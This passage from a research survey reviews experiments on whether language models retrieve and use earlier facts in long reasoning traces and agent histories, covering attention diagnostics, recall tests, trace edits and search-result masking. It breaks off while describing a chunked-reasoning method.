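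At each step of a new task, Hong and colleagues added up these heads' attention to each step of the record and multiplied it by the length of the prompt to offset dilution. When an agent failed, another language model found the first faulty step and the part of the record that showed the correct action. They then read the attention at the faulty step and sorted the failures into three groups:

- **Attended but wrong.** An agent that should have heated a mug in a microwave attended strongly to the right step of the record, but opened the microwave instead. The step contained a misleading remark about opening it.
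- **Missed.** An agent followed the record closely through steps 5 and 6. At step 7 its attention to the record lapsed, and it went to a countertop instead of putting down some bread.
- **Distracted.** An agent that should have picked up a bar of soap went to a sink. Another step of the record, which described going to the sink, received more attention than the right one.

Step distance does not explain the lapse at step 7, although the lapse looks like a locality failure. The agent and the record advanced together, so the step the agent needed was always about the same number of steps back.

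The sorting relies on thresholds that the researchers chose. A step counts as highly attended if its score is more than 1.5 times the average and more than half the highest score in the run. In one science task, these thresholds were about 95 and 204. The right step scored 242 and the distractor barely qualified at 208, so the failure counts as a distraction even though the right step received more attention.

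Hong and colleagues compare each failure with the ideal use of the record, not with a matched correct run. In the mug and bread examples, the agents succeeded after the researchers rewrote the record, and they attended to the right part of it at the decisive step. But the rewriting changed both the wording and the attention, so we can't tell which mattered. The record is also part of the prompt, and an agent may treat results from its own reasoning differently.

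### The dispute over attention as explanation

All these diagnoses assume that attention provides some evidence of how a model reached its output. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged that assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. They searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from a trained model's own but left its prediction almost unchanged, and found such weights for many examples.

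For example, if an attention head attends to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0 and weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, its output is 0.7. Swapping the first two weights leaves the output unchanged, but a different token would now look most important in an attention plot.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the parts of the model that compute them, so a real model might never produce the alternatives. They instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticised this test too. A model that must copy another model's predictions, including its mistakes, tends to learn the same patterns and therefore similar attention. If the test does find different attention, that attention may be a second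 valid explanation.

Later work found that the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such alternative models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get them to produce different attention. Looking up a coefficient in a trace resembles question answering. The swap in the example works only because two tokens have the same value. If only one token held the 36, no other weighting within that head could supply it. But reasoning traces often repeat results, so a model may have several interchangeable copies to read.

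A 2019 experiment cited by Dangal and Shakya may matter more for locality bias. Researchers found that they could remove most of a model's attention heads with little loss of performance. An average attention curve weights every head equally, so its shape may partly reflect heads that contribute little to performance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention patterns can look sensible without showing what a model uses, and that only an intervention, such as removing a head, can establish causes.

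Saliency partly answers this objection, because it gives a low score to attention that hardly affects the prediction. But a gradient measures only the effect of a very small change in an attention weight. It does not show what would happen if the model attended much more strongly to a step it had ignored, or if that step were absent.

### Longer traces and confused models

Failed traces are often longer than correct ones, and length by itself reduces attention to any early text. In Raghu and Pandev's data, longer responses were less likely to be correct and had lower attention to the image (a correlation of −0.43 between length and attention). Attention still predicted correct answers in 148 of 180 statistical models that also included length, so length does not fully explain the relationship between attention and correctness.

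*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) adjusts for length by sampling 101 evenly spaced positions from every response. This matches the middle of a short response with the middle of a long one, but attention is still more diluted in the long one. Halfway through a 10,000-token trace, the model spreads its attention over 5,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 halfway through a 2,000-token trace.

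Confusion is harder to rule out because a confused model may have no useful earlier result to return to. Local or scattered attention would then be a symptom of the failure, not its cause. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* found a strong link between attention and correctness that fits this explanation. Three annotators looked at how a distilled 8-billion-parameter model read its trace while writing the final answer. They judged that the model's attention moved forward through the trace and returned to key points in 48 of 50 correct solutions but only 4 of 50 wrong ones.

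In a random sample of 200 solutions, most of them correct, 98% of those with orderly reading had the right answer. Disorderly reading was a less reliable sign of a wrong answer, since about a third of the solutions with it were also correct. The researchers interpret orderly reading as a sign that the model is certain of its solution. A flawed trace could make the model uncertain, so the error may come before the disorderly reading.

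One of their cases is closer to a true carry-forward failure. The model reached the correct result in its trace but gave a wrong final answer, and its attention was spread widely over the trace as it wrote that answer. The cause is still unclear. The trace was long and contained many reconsiderations that began with "wait", so the model may have found the correct result but failed to identify it as correct.

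Narrowing attention could have caused an error only if it began before the first faulty step, so the order of events could help to separate cause from symptom. The self-intensity scores of Xu and colleagues average over all the reasoning steps, so the score for the AIME trace mixes the steps that led to the mistake with the model's attempt to recover from it.

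## Recall tests: can the model still retrieve a fact after reasoning?

A recall test checks directly whether a model can reproduce a fact after it has written some reasoning. The experimenters know the fact and where it is in the text, so they can score the answer without measuring attention, even for commercial models whose attention outsiders cannot inspect. To show that distance causes an error, though, an experiment has to vary only the distance, and few do.

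### The lost-in-thought experiment

Whitecross and Rahimi gave models a dictionary in which each key is a number and each value is a random string of ten letters and digits. In the direct version, they gave the model a key, such as 1837, and asked for its value. In the reasoning version, they replaced the key with a mathematics problem whose solution is the key. The prompts ran from 4K to 128K tokens. The researchers also varied the format of the dictionary and whether the question came before or after it.

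Whitecross and Rahimi tested five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one of them with its thinking mode both on and off. The models still solved most of the mathematics, but every one did much worse at the lookup that followed. The researchers call this "lost in thought". The table gives average accuracy for prompts of 4K to 32K tokens. Its last column shows how many more reasoning tokens the model wrote than in the direct version.

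| Model | Direct lookup | Lookup after reasoning | Same, with key and start of entry supplied | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% | 1,264 |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5% | 7.7% | 22.2% | 91 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1% | 32.0% | 32.8% | −1,973 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 37.7% | 828 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2% | 47.6% | 53.2% | 236 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% | 393 |

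With prompts of 64K to 128K tokens, direct lookup fell to between 16% and 43%, and no model exceeded 15% after reasoning.

A model could fail the reasoning version because it lost track of the key or because it could not find the matching row. The fourth column reports a test to distinguish these causes. For each model and prompt length, the researchers took 200 cases where the model had solved the problem. They cut the text off where the model first tried to look up the value, then inserted the correct key and the exact start of its dictionary entry. The model only had to copy the remaining characters.

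This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 27.1% to 40.7%, recovering about a quarter of what it had lost, but did not improve Qwen3-8B's score with thinking on. Most of the loss in these models therefore occurs after the model has worked out what to look for.

In one case, with a prompt of only about 4K tokens, Qwen3-8B correctly found that the key was 2880. It listed more than 250 keys from the dictionary and then gave a value that was wrong in all ten characters. When the researchers cut the text off earlier and supplied "2880," as the start of the entry, the model wrote the same wrong value. Because two different continuations led to the same string, the error is unlikely to be a chance slip in choosing one token.

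### Why distance does not explain the loss

The direct lookups show roughly how much distance lowers these models' accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's direct accuracy fell from 80.6% to 25.5% when the prompts grew from 4K–32K tokens to 64K–128K. With the shorter prompts, solving a problem before the lookup lowered its accuracy to 27.1%. So 1,264 extra tokens of reasoning lowered accuracy nearly as much as tens of thousands of extra dictionary tokens. The longer dictionaries also contain more competing entries, so the effect of distance alone must be smaller than the direct lookups suggest.

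ProLong-8B, a version of Llama trained further on very long texts, is an even clearer case. It wrote only 91 extra tokens, yet its accuracy fell to 7.7%, below its 30.3% accuracy on direct lookups in the longest prompts. The models that wrote the most also didn't lose the most accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B wrote three and a half times as many extra tokens as Qwen3-8B with thinking off, and both lost about 34 points.

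Skipped lookups could account for R1-Distill-Llama-8B's entire 29-point loss, which would otherwise seem to be the strongest evidence against distance as the cause, because the model wrote almost 2,000 fewer tokens than in the direct version. It attempted the lookup in only 41% of the cases in which it had solved the problem. If it solved nearly all the problems, 32 correct answers from 41 attempts would be a success rate of 78%, which is better than its direct accuracy. ProLong also skipped about a third of its lookups, but that is far too few to explain its fall to 7.7%. The argument against distance is strongest for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models, which attempted the lookup at least 95% of the time.

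### Interference from similar text

Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that the reasoning tokens interfere with retrieval because they resemble the target. This is plausible for numbers. To copy the value for 2880, a model has to find an earlier 2880 and continue with whatever came after it. Once the model has solved the problem, the trace contains several nearby copies of 2880, followed by a full stop or a remark about the next step. An attention head that attends to the most recent 2880 would land on one of those copies. Because similar tokens cause the most dilution, a few hundred of them could impair retrieval even though thousands of dictionary rows do not.

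The researchers did not test whether interference causes the drop in accuracy. They could have replaced the mathematics with an equally long passage about something else, or used words as keys so that the calculation no longer resembled the dictionary. If interference is the cause, accuracy should recover in both cases. ProLong's result is harder to explain this way, because 91 extra tokens leave little room for interfering text.

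Alternatively, switching between tasks may cause the errors. A model that has been writing its own sentences may keep doing so when it should copy, and produce a string that only looks like a dictionary value. The table can't separate this explanation from interference, because every model in the reasoning version both switched tasks and wrote similar numbers.

### Recalling the model's own text

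The dictionary is part of the prompt, whereas a carry-forward failure involves something the model wrote itself. Marjanović and colleagues tested recall of the model's own text by having DeepSeek-R1 restate a historical fact after ten AIME problems. They first planned to separate the two statements with about 30,000 tokens on random topics, but the model could not write to a set length.

In 15 of the 50 trials, the model never stated a fact at the start, so the success rate of nearly 85% comes from only 35 trials. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points. In some of the failures, the model had begun to write gibberish, so these were not ordinary forgetting. It also wrote gibberish in some tests with long prompts, although it found a planted fact in 95 of 100 texts of 120K tokens.

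Recall was much better than in the dictionary test, as the interference hypothesis would predict, since ten algebra problems contain little that resembles a sentence about history. But the test is easy in other ways. The model chose the fact, so if it had lost the original, it might well choose the same one again. It could also have repeated the fact between problems, which would have shortened the distance. A stricter test would have the model write down a random number at the start, and would include a check of the trace for repetitions.

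A result such as the +36sinθ in the AIME solution has something in common with both tests. The model derived it, just as it chose the historical fact, but many similar terms surround it, as in the dictionary. The 85% is therefore probably too high for intermediate results in mathematics.

### Forgotten formatting instructions

A model also has to remember instructions. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) used 90 prompts that each combined a writing task with a rule a program can check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. Mittal then appended a question or a set of math problems to each prompt and counted how often the model still obeyed the rule.

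Without the extra work, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B followed the rules 86% to 89% of the time. With five added mathematics problems, this fell to between 67% and 72%. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. A single added problem lowered DeepSeek's compliance with the closing-phrase rule by 50 points, while compliance with rules about forbidden words held up in all three models. Mittal explains that a rule about forbidden words applies at every token, whereas a closing phrase is due only after hundreds of tokens of other work.

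Some of these failures may have a simpler explanation than distance. A model could write the essay, end it with the required phrase, and then solve the added problem. The program would mark this as a failure because the phrase no longer ends the whole response, even though the model remembered the rule and misjudged what it applied to. The test also used only six prompts for each type of rule. Adding text did not always reduce compliance, since DeepSeek obeyed 78.5% of the time with one added problem, 84.4% with three and 72.2% with five.

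In a second version, Mittal labelled the rule as important and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above. Compliance rose to 90–100%. The reminder did not repeat the rule, so the rule was no closer to the answer than before. This suggests that the models could retrieve the rule all along but needed a cue to use it. However, the second version also dropped the original writing task, and having less to do may partly explain why the models often scored higher than they had without any added work.

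### Separating distance from length

Text between a fact and its use puts the fact farther away and also dilutes it in a longer context. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) varied distance and dilution separately in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler.

With essays added as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on these problems fell by 24.2%. It recited them in a separate run, so the result shows that the model can retrieve a problem when asked to, but not that it did so while solving it.

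One example is a carry-forward failure. In the problem, x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not find x3. A long prompt can apparently disrupt reasoning even when the needed result is only a few steps back.

Two further variants separate the causes:

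- **Length without distance.** Du and colleagues put spaces before the evidence and left the question directly after it. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B.
- **Distance without competition.** They put the filler between the evidence and the question but blocked all attention to it. The models read the same text as in the short version, with a gap of 30,000 positions in the middle. Llama lost 50 points when it had to add three numbers from a list of 50, and 19.6 points on grade-school word problems.

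The second variant is the best evidence in these tests that distance alone can do harm. Du and colleagues describe the result as an effect of length, but the number of tokens the model could read had not changed. The gap may do harm for a reason other than distance, though, because models are not normally trained with 30,000 empty positions. On a programming test, Llama lost 50 points with the gap but only 19.4 when it could read the spaces. If competition for attention were the only other factor, Llama should have lost less with the gap.

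### Position in the prompt

When a question needs two facts, researchers can vary the distance between them. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, placed two relevant documents among 16 irrelevant ones and divided the 18 positions into a beginning, middle and end of six each. When both relevant documents were in the same part, moving them up to five places apart typically changed accuracy by less than 3%.

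When the two documents were in different parts, accuracy fell to about the level of the worse part. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Weakest Link Law". If a model finds one fact 90% of the time and the other 50%, it can use both in at most 50% of cases, or in 45% if the two lookups are independent. A step that combines a recent result with an old one would have the same problem, because finding the recent result doesn't help if the model misses the old one.

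Accuracy was sometimes lower when the documents were closer to the question. Moving both documents from the beginning of the context to the end, next to the question, lowered Ministral-8B's accuracy by 14.7%, although the paper elsewhere describes this model as favouring recent text. When the documents were at the end, telling the models which two held the answer raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points on questions drawn from Wikipedia, so the models could evidently combine the facts once they had found them.

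These results do not show that distance is harmless in a trace. The experiment varied the distance between two facts, and only over a few documents, whereas step distance is measured from a fact to the point where the model needs it. Distance may also matter more as the context fills up. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open-weight models with context windows of 8K to 128K tokens. When the input took up no more than half the window, accuracy was lowest for facts in the middle. With longer inputs, the advantage for facts at the beginning faded, and models did better the closer a fact was to the end.

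Veseli and colleagues paired each reasoning question with a simpler one that asked only for a fact needed to answer it. When they counted only cases where the model answered the simpler question correctly, most of the effect of position on reasoning disappeared. So position mainly affects whether a model finds a fact, and has less effect on how the model uses it. A trace of 10,000 tokens fills 8% of a 128K window, far below the point where this shift begins. Agents that collect long documents over many turns are more likely to reach that point.

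### Accuracy over many steps

Models become less accurate as a task requires more steps, but this doesn't by itself show that they lose early information. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu had models rearrange a row of up to 16 items by swapping neighbouring items until the row matched a target. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed at least 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. For twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 swaps.

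Much of this decline would occur even if the model's error rate per step stayed constant. A success rate of 78% over 10 steps corresponds to an error rate of about 2.5% per step. At that rate, accuracy would be 47% after 30 steps and 29% after 50. The actual figures are lower, so the error rate per step must also rise with depth. Guo and colleagues argue that attention becomes too spread out for the model to keep track of the current arrangement.

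The evidence for this is limited. More widely spread attention was correlated with lower accuracy in five open-weight models (−0.68 to −0.74), but both change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors, by the paper's own estimate. Puzzles that need 50 swaps may also be harder than those that need 10 for other reasons.

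Puzzle depth also doesn't measure how far back a model must look, because a model that writes out the full arrangement after every swap needs only the previous step, whether it is on its fifth swap or its fiftieth. The most common error, a state transposition, made up 35% of the failures. A model can make that error while copying the line just above, much as the AIME model did with the sines. When the researchers cut Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128K tokens to 8K, it still dropped below 50% at about 28 swaps. This rules out a lack of space in the context window as the cause, but it does not test how far back the model can look.

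In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

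To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's history. With every earlier total correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further when they put wrong totals into the history, and the drop grew as they added more errors, even though the distances were the same in both cases. Models apparently become more error-prone when their context contains their own mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

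Reasoning traces often contain errors, so self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, could be mistaken for an effect of distance. But models that reasoned before each answer did not show self-conditioning. They could also complete many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A model has to track a running total exactly, so GPT-5's result is evidence against a general limit of 20 to 30 steps, although a single number is easier to carry forward than an arrangement of 16 items.

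### When reasoning improves retrieval

Reasoning can also make retrieval more reliable. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 short records through a text of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them. Thinking raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 pairs of thinking and non-thinking modes or models.

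The attention weights of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B suggest why. Without thinking, certain heads spread their attention over all the records at once just before the model answered. With thinking, the model listed the records one by one, and just before each new item some heads attended mainly to the next record in the text. The model therefore split one difficult retrieval into several easy ones, each with its own query.

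Distance and length still reduced accuracy. With five records and thinking enabled, Ministral-3-8B's accuracy fell from 96.7% in texts of 1,000 tokens to 70% in texts of 20,000. Shan and colleagues approximate the chance of a correct count as (1 − γ)ᴺ, where N is the number of records and γ is the chance of an error on each one. By this formula, γ rose from about 0.7% to 6.9%. An error rate that is acceptable for one lookup can therefore make an answer that depends on many lookups unreliable.

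The results probably differ from those of the dictionary test because of what the model reasons about. In the counting task, every line of the trace concerns the records and leads to the next one, whereas in the dictionary task the model works on algebra and then has to turn to something unrelated. The records also stand out from the surrounding essays, while a dictionary row sits among hundreds that look like it. Thinking had both effects on Qwen3-8B, lowering its accuracy on direct lookups from 82.2% to 72.9% but raising it from 47.6% to 53.4% when the model had to solve a problem first.

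### From small models to frontier models

Whitecross and Rahimi tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models do better on most of the related tests. Llama-3.1-8B lost 48% on the addition task with 30,000 spaces in the prompt, but Du and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still answered every question correctly. GPT-4o lost 7 points on word problems, however. Guo and colleagues found that models with about 70 billion parameters fell below 50% at 28 swaps, while the small ones did so at 19 or 20.

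Larger models still have some weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues found that self-conditioning did not shrink in larger models, and all three models that forgot Mittal's formatting rules are well above 8 billion parameters. Small models can also do well with training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 23.0% to 97.6% on short versions of the reasoning lookup after Whitecross and Rahimi trained it to quote its evidence word for word.

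The percentages from the dictionary test are therefore a poor guide to how often a frontier model of late 2026 would fail. The general pattern is more likely to carry over, since any model may retrieve a fact less reliably in the middle of other work than when asked for it directly. A high score on direct retrieval does not rule this out, since Qwen3-8B with thinking off had the best direct score in the test and still lost 35 points when it had to solve a problem first.

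## Experiments that edit or delete earlier text

If a model no longer uses an early part of its trace, changing or deleting that part should leave the answer unchanged. But the answer can change even if the model doesn't look back at the edited part, because the edit may alter later steps that the model does use. If the answer stays the same, the model may no longer have needed the early part, or it may have needed it and failed to use it.

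### A wrong answer in the first step

Liao and colleagues tested how a faulty start affects a model's reasoning on AIME problems. They took the final write-up from a model's correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new trace. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively". For the faulty version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working.

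A distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters gave the right final answer 94.8% of the time after the correct first step, but 28.5% of the time after the faulty one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

The 7-billion-parameter model wrote only about 1,100 more tokens after the faulty step, so the error was always close to the text being generated. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000, which makes its result better evidence that early text can affect the end of a long trace. The faulty step was unusually persuasive, though, because it contained a complete solution in which only the result was wrong. Checking the method would reveal no mistake, which gives some reason to accept the result. The accuracy of eight models fell by at most 11.4% on a benchmark that Liao and colleagues built from questions with faulty first steps.

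### One bad step among good ones

Models usually recover from a single bad step when the rest of the trace is sound. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited correct traces from nine open-weight reasoning models. They cut each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven edits, and had the same model continue eight times. Six of the edits affected only the end of the remaining text:

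- a correct step written by another model
- a wrong step
- an invented mathematical fact
- random characters scattered through the last step
- a Wikipedia paragraph in place of the last step
- the opening of an unrelated trace in place of the last step

The other edit reworded everything up to the cut.

On nearly all problems, most models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Early edits tended to do more harm than late ones, and the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) recovered least often. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps separated by some reasoning.

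These results are compatible with the large drops that Liao and colleagues found. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and they kept the correct steps before the cut. In the AIME test, the trace began with the faulty solution.

The models handled most edits immediately, typically by writing "Wait" and questioning what they had just read. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding "Wait" by hand sometimes helped. On logic puzzles, it raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when an unrelated opening appeared 10% of the way through.

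Rewording the whole trace did the most consistent damage, even though it preserved the content. The reworded text expressed doubt less often, in 6.8% of sentences, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6%. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces than before. Earlier text can therefore influence a model through its style as well as its facts, although the last few reworded sentences may be enough to set that style.

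Whether a model recovered depended more on its own ability than on which model had written the earlier text. Von Recum and colleagues had one model continue an edited trace that another had begun. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces. The smaller model recovered on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, only slightly more than the 65.3% on its own traces.

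None of these edits tests how far back a model looks. The model always resumes directly after the edited step, so an edit 10% of the way through the trace is no further from the next token than an edit at 90%. Early edits probably do more harm because fewer correct steps come before them and more work remains.

### A step's effect along the chain

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much a model's confidence depends on a given step. They corrupted the step, for example by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, deleted everything after it, and examined the scores for the possible answers before the softmax. The model's confidence is the score of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong answer, divided by the typical spread of the model's scores. They call the relative loss of confidence normalized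 logit difference decay (NLDD):

NLDD = 100 × (clean confidence − corrupted confidence) / |clean confidence|

If corruption lowers the confidence from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. If it lowers the confidence to −1, so that a wrong answer scores higher than the correct one, the NLDD is 125. A negative value means the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on problems with 8 to 16 steps. They report that a step's effect peaks about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, a point they call the "reasoning horizon", and then falls. Individual peaks vary more widely, from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16.

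The corrupted step is always the last one the model sees, so its distance from the answer stays the same and only the amount of reasoning before it changes. A late peak is therefore not evidence for locality bias, even though it seems to show that the steps nearest the end matter most. The fall after the peak is also ambiguous because, as Ye and colleagues point out, a late step may have little effect if the steps before it were already enough to answer the question.

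A model may also ignore a step because it never needed the trace. Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of questions correctly on a set of logic puzzles. Its average NLDD was −52.5, meaning that its confidence in the correct answer rose when the researchers corrupted its reasoning, so forgetting does not explain why it ignored those steps.

### Direct and relayed influence

An early step can affect a later one without the model rereading it. Take three steps:

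- **A:** x = 12
- **B:** 2x = 24
- **C:** 2x + 5 = 29

A can influence C by two routes:

- **Direct:** A → C
- **Relayed:** A → B → C

Suppose researchers change A to x = 13 and the model rewrites the rest. B becomes 26 and C becomes 31, even if the model never attends to A while writing C. This test measures the direct route from A to C together with the route through B. To isolate the direct route, researchers must keep the wording of B and hide A. If the model still predicts 29, it didn't need A once it had B.

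*Thought Anchors* applied both kinds of test to the same 20 traces. To measure a sentence's total effect, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. They discarded continuations from the second set if the replacement sentence had the same meaning as the original. They then compared how often each later sentence appeared in the two sets, in the same or similar words. If a conclusion appears in 80% of continuations with the sentence and 30% without it, the sentence's effect on that conclusion is 0.5.

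To measure the direct effect, they left the text unchanged and blocked attention to the sentence in every head and layer. They then recorded how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

The two measures agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, though it was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This pattern would be expected if distant sentences act mainly through the steps in between. However, noise in the resampling estimates also lowers the correlation, and a correlation does not measure what share of the influence is direct. Blocking attention may also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the sentence's content.

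The block stopped every later token from attending to A, including the tokens of B. B's wording stayed the same, but its keys and values no longer contained information obtained by attending to A. The test therefore separates influence carried by B's written words from influence carried by attention. It does not isolate the effect of attending to A while writing C, which would require blocking A only for the tokens of C.

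Resampling can also underrate a necessary step. Bogdan and colleagues found that resampling plans and expressions of doubt changed the final answer more than resampling calculations did. When they instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. The likely reason is that a model often redoes a calculation it has lost. Resampling might therefore make the derivation of +36sinθ in the AIME example seem unimportant, although the correct answer depends on it.

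Relayed influence explains how a faulty first step can do so much damage in models that attend little to early text. If the model repeats a wrong number just once in each new stretch of the trace, the number stays close to where the model is writing.

### A nearby conclusion against distant evidence

An error in a reasoning trace can override correct evidence in the prompt. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, gave models questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They took traces that had led four Qwen3 models to correct answers and replaced the correct answer in each trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. The prompt still contained all the evidence, but 40% to 64% of the answers became wrong.

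In a related experiment, the researchers changed a fact in the evidence after the model had written its trace. For example, the trace might give one birthplace for Jimmy Fallon and the edited evidence another. With the evidence in its normal place before the trace, models repeated the trace's outdated conclusion in 66% to 87% of these cases. The researchers then sent the same material as a new request, with the trace first and the evidence last. Three models followed the evidence 30 to 61 percentage points more often. On one of the two question sets, the share of cases in which gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence rose from 24% to 78%.

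The new request also had different instructions and presented the trace as text from the user. But in two of the three models, the order of the text accounted for most of the difference. In those two, much of the trace's advantage came from being closer to the answer, as locality bias predicts.

Preferring the trace is usually sensible, because a conclusion normally agrees with the evidence behind it, but it is a mistake when the conclusion is wrong or out of date. Larger models handled these conflicts only somewhat better. In the normal layout, the share of answers that followed the evidence rose from 8.7% for Qwen3-4B to 21.4% for Qwen3-32B.

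### Deleting old search results

Because search agents pay little attention to old results, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents need them. They kept the results of the latest five turns and replaced each older result with a placeholder that recorded the tool called and the request. They left the agent's reasoning and any error messages in the context.

The table shows some of the results. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents, while GAIA and xBench use the live web. All the BrowseComp-Plus rows are for AgentIR, the best of the three search systems in the study.

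| Agent model | Benchmark | All results visible | Old results masked | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | BrowseComp-Plus | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | BrowseComp-Plus | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | BrowseComp-Plus | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | xBench | 70.0% | 78.0% | +8.0 |
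| GPT-OSS-120B | GAIA | 72.8% | 68.0% | −4.8 |

Masking helped most when a model of moderate ability used a good search system. With a weak keyword search, the gains were 2.7 to 6.6 points, because the results contained too little useful evidence. The strongest agents gained little or lost accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the agents' ability to ignore irrelevant text without masking.

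The pattern has exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max was among the strongest agents and still gained 3.8 points on BrowseComp-Plus with masking, while GPT-OSS-120B gained on one live-web test and lost on the other. Judging by their scores, those two tests had only about 100 questions each, so a few questions can decide whether masking appears to help.

Masking old results can leave accuracy almost unchanged even when some of those results were useful, because the answers it corrects offset the ones it spoils. For GPT-OSS-120B on BrowseComp-Plus, masking corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it corrected about three for every one it spoiled.

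The agents could also reopen a masked page, so old results were hidden but still accessible. With masking, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made an average of 53.5 more tool calls per question, and some of its gain may come from the extra searching. When masking caused a wrong answer, the agent had typically spent many more turns searching again for the information that had been masked.

These gains count against the view that agents fail because they neglect old text. If Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had failed mainly because it gave old results too little attention, deleting them should not have raised its accuracy by almost 12 points. The little attention it still gave these results may have done more harm than good, or the shorter context may have helped in other ways.

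### Removing an image halfway through

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) had QVQ-72B-Preview, a model that reasons about images, solve mathematics problems with diagrams. They cut off its reasoning at one of eight points, removed the image from the prompt, and let the model finish from its own text. They left out the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer without the image.

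Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Removing it halfway through lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, from 43.1% to 40.9%. The researchers also cleared the stored keys and values, so the model had to reread its own text without the image. By the halfway point, that text apparently contained almost everything the model would use from the image.

The experiment shows that the model made little use of the image in the second half of its reasoning, but the result would be the same if the model had already copied every length and angle correctly. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on its own text and forgets the image, and their remedy is to show it the image again. There was room for improvement, since more than half of the answers were wrong even when the image stayed in view, but this experiment does not show whether another look would have helped.

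### Keeping only the last line

The final answer may depend on very little of the trace. Li and colleagues deleted everything but the last line of the trace before Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B answered. On both sets of questions, accuracy stayed within 2.0 points of what it was with the full trace. Deleting only the last line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

The last line usually states the conclusion, so the model had little to do except copy it. This result therefore applies to the step from a finished trace to an answer. A model in the middle of a derivation may still need several earlier results, and no single line is likely to contain them all.

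### Reasoning in chunks

Chunked reasoning tests whether a model can keep working while its earlier steps disappear. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, developed a method called Delethink, which works as follows:

1. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
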